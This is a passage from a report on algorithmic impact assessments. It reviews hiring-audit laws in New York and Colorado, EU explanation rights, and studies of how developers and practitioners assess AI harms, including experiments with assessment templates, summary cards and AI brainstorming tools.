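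European standards bodies are also drafting a standard on bias. Once the EU formally accepts such a standard, a builder that follows it is legally presumed to have met the requirements the standard covers. Napolitano reported that the draft only recommends testing real-world outcomes, so a builder could meet the standard without finding out what happened to the people its system rejected. Builders often can't get that information from the customers who deploy their systems, but the drafters could still require outcome tests wherever those customers already have the records.

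CECU, a Spanish consumer organisation, argues in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) that people should be able to challenge an assessment and hold a deployer to the assessment's recommendations. It also calls for authorities to review assessments before harm occurs and for funding for public participation. These proposals address a weakness that is obvious in New York, where Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to read an audit before an employer starts using the tool.

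Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required many businesses to carry out yearly impact assessments of AI systems that influenced important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Legislators repealed this requirement in May 2026, before it took effect. From January 2027, a new law will instead give people notice, an explanation and human review.

Businesses have reasonable objections to compulsory assessments. An assessment costs much the same whether a company hires ten people a year or ten thousand, so small companies pay more per decision. The 2024 law also required businesses to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by algorithms, and a company might not learn what that meant until someone took it to court, where its own careful assessment could be used as evidence against it.

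Rules that differ by location make compliance more work for employers. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, describes the complexity of following both New York's audit law and changes to Illinois law that took effect in January 2026. The Illinois changes require notice and prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions.

The main argument for assessments is that they can prevent harm before anyone has to complain. They can also find patterns that no individual can see. If a woman doesn't get an interview, an explanation might cite her lack of experience without showing that the software didn't penalize equally inexperienced men. A human reviewer who looks only at her application will probably miss the pattern too.

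Colorado's new rights are better suited than assessments to mistakes about one person, such as a lender's record that a farmer missed a payment she had made. An assessment could easily overlook her case, while a reviewer could correct it in minutes. Because the two approaches deal with different problems, a state that can afford both should have both. Exempting small companies or limiting assessments to the most serious decisions would reduce the cost without giving up prevention entirely. It is hard to say how much Colorado lost, because its assessments might have been as thin as many of New York's audits.

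### Rights to an explanation

The strength of a right to an explanation depends on which decisions it covers and how specific the explanation must be. New York's law requires employers to tell applicants what a tool assesses, but not why it rejected them. Employers must also tell applicants how to request an alternative process, if one is available, but they don't have to provide one.

Under EU data protection law, someone who is subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court said that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used their personal data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. A company that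 claims the details are a trade secret must give them to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer can see.

A company could try to avoid this right by having an employee approve each decision. Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes that gap by covering decisions a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

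The Canadian government's own review found it unclear what counted as a "meaningful explanation". A better rule would require explanations to let people find an error and know how to challenge it, the same test suggested for the lender's refusal letters.

### Does a legal duty turn assessments into paperwork?

Much of New York's record supports this criticism. An employer can decide that the law doesn't apply, rely on an audit of made-up data, or publish a very poor result and change nothing. The department missed most of the problems the Comptroller's auditors found. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

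But the law did produce information that employers had little reason to publish voluntarily. Without that information, researchers could not have discovered that race data was missing for many applicants or that some auditors used random scores. Canada's forms often contain too little detail, but because departments have to publish them, outsiders can point to the questions that need longer answers.

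Neither record shows how often an assessment led someone to repair or abandon a system, but such changes may have gone unrecorded. An employer might drop a biased tool after a private audit and never publish the result, and a Canadian department might change a design before it files the form. New York City could ask employers which tools they stopped using and why. Its *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how automated tools affect employees, but if the study covers only employees, it will miss the applicants whom the tools screened out.

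Most of the parts of New York's law that failed could plausibly be fixed. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency keep every audit in one public archive. They also want auditors to calculate how far missing data could change the results. These changes would make the audits easier to find and check, but an employer could still say that it didn't need an audit.

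The city could deal with this by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no tool covered by the law. If an employer uses screening software it considers exempt, the statement should name the software and explain how much weight its scores get. This would take an honest employer perhaps an hour. The department could inspect a random sample of statements each year, including those from employers nobody has complained about, and fine any employer whose statement is false.

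## Surveys and interviews on how assessments are done

Public records can show that an assessment is missing or thin, but they rarely show why. To find out, researchers have interviewed the people who build and test AI, sat in on their meetings, and watched them use assessment tools. One reason assessments are missing or thin is that builders often start with little information from the companies that trained the models they are using.

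### What model developers tell builders

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that companies published on how they tested the models they were releasing, and 248 later sources, such as research papers and public rankings of models. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, and the rest came at least partly from developers.

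The researchers scored the reporting on seven topics from 0 to 3:

- 0 means that there was nothing on the topic.
- 1 means a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias.
- 2 means a concrete result with too little about the method.
- 3 means enough detail for a reader to understand the test and interpret the result.

A developer could get 1 point for environmental and financial costs by listing the hardware it used, since a reader could estimate those costs from the list.

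Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64, but part of this gap comes from the scoring. A developer got 0 for every topic it left out, whereas the researchers appear to have scored third parties only on the topics those parties had chosen to study, so a paper on bias did not lose points for leaving out electricity. The 0.77 also seems to include fuller reports that developers published later. Release reports alone scored about 0.56, going by the quarterly averages.

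Two-thirds of the release reports didn't cover bias at all, which accounts for most of the zeros. The reports that did cover it averaged about 2.1.

| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it |
|---|---|
| Working conditions of people who label data and moderate content | 92% |
| Privacy | 83% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% |
| Environmental cost | 59% |
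| Financial cost | 54% |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% |

Reporting on bias and the environment has also declined. These yearly averages are calculated from the study's quarterly figures.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release reports | 17 | 38 | 74 | 47 |
| Bias | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Environmental cost | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

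Newer developers that report little could explain some of this decline, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines between successive models from Meta, Google and Anthropic. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely for the latest one in the study. Bias reporting, but not environmental reporting, recovered in the third quarter of 2025. It reached 1.09, though that figure covers only 11 reports.

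The researchers also interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models. One, who worked at a company, said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. The same person said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies left out environmental costs to avoid looking bad. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts, so the interviews can't show how common these motives are. The motives do fit the scores, because developers reported most often on sensitive content, where a bad answer can publicly embarrass a company.

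Outsiders with access to a model can fill some of the gaps by asking it questions to test for bias, but only the developer knows how much computing power it used for training, where its data came from, and how much it paid the people who labelled the data. None of the third-party sources in the study evaluated labour conditions. Even developers may lack some of the facts. One interviewee said that some companies that rent out computing power won't reveal a data centre's postcode, which makes the environmental impact harder to work out.

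Outside testers also concentrate on popular models, especially American ones. A builder that chooses a lesser-known model because it handles a local language better may find no independent tests of it.

A builder would learn little from a high score anyway. Reuel and colleagues measured how much detail the reports gave, not whether the tests were good, so a clear description of a poor test could score 3. They also studied models rather than applications. The builder of the bean service could not use even an excellent bias report on a language model to find out whether women in Embu get worse advice than men.

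The builder therefore has to test its own application for bias and unequal performance. It can't measure the labour and energy that went into the model, but it can ask for the figures before signing a contract. A small non-profit has little leverage over a large AI company, but a government or foundation that funds many applications has more, and could make disclosure a condition of funding.

### Effects on society that nobody is assigned to examine

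Reuel and colleagues left out a model's wider effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of power because these depend on how people use it. This was reasonable for a study of models, but model developers can use the same argument to avoid examining such effects. Application builders can reply that one application is too small to change the job market or the climate. Both may be right about their own part, but nobody assesses the combined effects.

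Suppose five employers each use different hiring software that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, and the programs make their mistakes independently. A qualified applicant who applies to all five has about a 1 in 3,000 chance (0.2^5) of being wrongly rejected by every one. If all five programs run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 1 in 5.

Each employer's error rate is 20% in both cases, so five careful audits could fail to reveal the difference. Real hiring programs probably fall somewhere in between. To find out where, someone would have to compare decisions about the same applicants across employers, and no single employer has the records to do that.

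Effects on jobs can add up in the same way. One farm chatbot may not change the number of human advisers, but a ministry that sees five such chatbots working may stop hiring advisers. None of the five builders made that decision, and each could honestly leave the effect out of its assessment.

The AI practitioners who helped Bogucka and colleagues design their report template struggled to define effects on anyone beyond direct users. They found it hard to think of realistic risks for the organisations, groups and societies that laws and standards refer to. The researchers therefore grouped the risks by the three levels that Weidinger and colleagues proposed, which the practitioners found more approachable.

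Clearer headings help a team fill in the box, but they don't give it data about other companies' applications. Someone who can see many applications at once, such as a regulator or a large funder, should check for shared problems. For example, the Gates Foundation and GIZ backed all five farm chatbots, so they could check whether several rely on the same model and give farmers the same wrong answer.

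### Why teams think an assessment is for someone else

Teams may not look for an effect even when it clearly falls within their own project. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions in 2023 at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible AI (RAI) practices. They also interviewed three data scientists and two members of the team in charge of these practices.

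The organisation had templates, training and staff who coached the data scientists through the steps, but these made little difference. Responsible AI came up only once in the project meetings, in passing. One data scientist skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation and filled in only what helped with her immediate task. Another team completed its templates afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the immediate reply was "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project."

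Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. Data scientists had heard many stories about race and gender bias, so they may have assumed that a project involving neither was safe. Such a project could still expose private data or work badly for disabled people. In the researchers' invented example, software that schedules lift repairs learns that one lift is rarely used and keeps postponing its repairs, but that lift is the only one a disabled employee can use.

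Time and authority affect assessments, as do attitudes. The data scientists had client deadlines and did the minimum when their managers asked for it. The staff promoting assessments could explain and encourage, but this did not get the data scientists to take part seriously. Nahar and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which employees who argued for more responsible technology met resistance from their leaders. An interviewee in the study of release reports said one non-profit had too few research staff to evaluate social impacts.

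These observations come from one organisation, and the researchers relied on notes because they could not record the meetings. They are still a useful warning to anyone who plans to solve the problem with another template. A manager who wants a serious assessment has to schedule time for it and be willing to delay the launch if it finds problems.

### Making the harms more vivid

Nahar and colleagues then tried to change how practitioners approached the task. They built a tool that uses a language model to write stories about surprising and severe harms that a practitioner's project might cause. They tested it with 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already advocates of responsible AI.

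Each participant first listed possible harms from a real project without seeing any stories. The tool then showed them either vivid stories or plain ones of similar length, and they considered a different kind of harm from the same project.

| Average per participant | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
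| Harms listed in the first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in the second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

One participant who worked on code-generation software first said that societal harms had little to do with his field. After reading the vivid stories, he recognised that his model might work worse for programmers whose code was not in English, which he had thought of as an ordinary technical fault.

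The difference between the groups is large for such a small study, but its cause is less clear. The vivid stories covered a wider range of harms, so they may have supplied some of the new categories directly instead of helping people think of their own. Participants also worked with a researcher present, which probably made them more diligent than they would be at their desks.

Vivid stories could also draw attention to the wrong risks. A language model rated 89% of the vivid stories as relevant, compared with 98% of the plain ones, and the researchers found some of the vivid ones overly dramatic. A team that spends its meeting on a spectacular but unlikely disaster may have no time left for a common fault. Stories therefore seem best for persuading people to start an assessment. The team then needs evidence about how likely each harm is.

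### Testing a report template and a card

Templates are easier to study than attitudes because researchers can give people two versions and compare them. Bogucka and colleagues designed a template with 14 practitioners and 6 compliance experts, revising it over several rounds. They then used it to write a report on an AI app for meetings, and asked 8 practitioners and 5 compliance experts to rate that report alongside one in a more typical format.

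The participants thought the new report was more complete and covered a broader range of impacts. They rated both reports as easy to use for people in different roles. The ages, qualifications and experience listed for all eight practitioners match those of the first eight people who helped design the template. This may be a mistake in the paper's table, but if they are the same people, they were judging their own work. The study also measured opinions about a finished report and did not test whether a team using the template would notice more problems.

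Most people affected by an application will never read a full assessment. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a short summary with the help of 12 people in focus groups. It lists a system's benefits, risks, safeguards and data, and gives contact details for reporting a problem.

They tested the card online with 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race. Participants read about two imaginary supermarket systems, one that recognised customers' faces at the checkout and one that read number plates in the car park. They saw a card for one system and a full report for the other. After reading each document, they wrote an email supporting or opposing the system, and two of the researchers graded the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had read.

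| | Email quality with report | Email quality with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card, and 70% of the public preferred it. This is good evidence that a short, well-designed summary helps people make an argument, but weaker evidence that it helps them reach the right conclusion. The graders rewarded emails that covered risks, data, benefits and safeguards, which the card sets out under clear headings, so someone could get a good grade by copying a point from each section.

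A card can also make a poor assessment look convincing. Some participants found the card too simple and wondered what it left out. Bogucka and colleagues could test this by including a serious problem, such as a high error rate for darker-skinned customers, in the full report but not on the card, and checking whether people who read only the card notice that something is missing.

An early version of the card suited readers aged 16 or 17, but many of the farmers who phone the bean service have less schooling than that. They would need to hear a much shorter version in Swahili.

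### Asking AI to list the harms

Six of the people who rated the report template wanted software to help fill it in. A language model suits this task because it can list many risks in seconds. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, developed such a tool in five workshops with 28 people. They then tested it in ten more workshops with 54 people, some of whom worked without it.

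People in the early workshops disliked a version of the tool that interrupted them with ideas, and one participant called it "patronising". The final version waited until the team asked for help. It could give hints, suggest or refine ideas, group similar ideas, and find real incidents involving similar systems. Teams used it to assess either a chatbot companion or an AI system for allocating kidneys for transplant.

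| Ideas listed | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Measures against risks | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

Teams with AI help produced more ideas for both systems, but only 16 of the 79 extra ideas for the chatbot and 4 of the 40 for the kidney system were risks. AI may therefore help teams less with finding risks they have overlooked than with producing ideas in general.

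Outside raters judged AI-assisted teams' ideas about the chatbot to be more plausible and easier to apply, but no more original. For the kidney system, they saw little difference in quality on most measures. The raters worked in law or AI engineering and were not chosen for medical knowledge, so they may have missed both good and bad ideas about transplants.

The totals are also uncertain because the study had few teams. It ran six workshops on the chatbot and four on kidneys, so it compared three teams with three and two with two. One unusually talkative team could account for much of any difference.

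The risks people thought of themselves tended to be more about long-term effects and society as a whole, while the AI's were mostly about what a model might get wrong. A team that relied on the tool would therefore probably neglect the wider effects that developers and builders already leave out.

Govers and colleagues found that participants preferred to come up with their own ideas first and then use AI to organise them or check for gaps. That order seems sensible, but one participant noticed that the team became "less critical of what the tool said" when time was short, which is a good reason not to leave the AI's suggestions until the last few minutes.

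The AI-assisted teams also felt less anxious about the chatbot and were more willing to recommend it to a friend. The researchers treat this as an improvement, but the chatbot was equally risky for both sets of teams. The experiment can't show whether the AI-assisted teams were calmer because the tool gave them a more accurate view of manageable risks, which would be reasonable, or because a long list of possible safeguards reassured them before anyone had built one, which would be a problem.

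### Finding risks and reducing harm

None of these studies measured whether an application later harmed fewer people. Finding more risks can reduce harm only if someone acts on the additional ones, and a very long list may make it harder to see which risk to deal with first.

The closest thing to evidence of action is a follow-up survey by Nahar and colleagues. Two months after the experiment, they asked 25 of the 29 participants whether they had changed anything, and nine replied. All six respondents who had seen the vivid stories described changes, such as recruiting a more varied group of people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. Of the three who had seen plain stories, one had made no changes, one had only a vague intention to use AI more responsibly, and one had plans they had not yet carried out.

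This is encouraging, but people who had done something were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked their answers. Even a change that did happen may not have worked. Amsterdam's staff carefully reweighted Smart Check's training data to address a real problem, but the model still did badly in the live pilot.

A better study would follow projects instead of participants. An organisation with many similar applications could randomly choose which ones get a full assessment before launch and which get only the usual checks. After a few months, testers who did not know which applications had been fully assessed could look for serious faults in all of them and measure how often users ran into those faults. Counting complaints would be easier but misleading, since a good assessment might add a complaints line and so increase the number of complaints.

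The main obstacle is sample size. If assessments reduced the share of applications with a serious fault from 60% to 40%, a study would need nearly 100 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than the thirteen that Eticas assessed with GIZ. A large technology company or a national government could reach that number. If its rules already require an assessment for every project, it could instead add a check after launch to a randomly chosen half of them and see whether those teams fix more of the problems they had listed.
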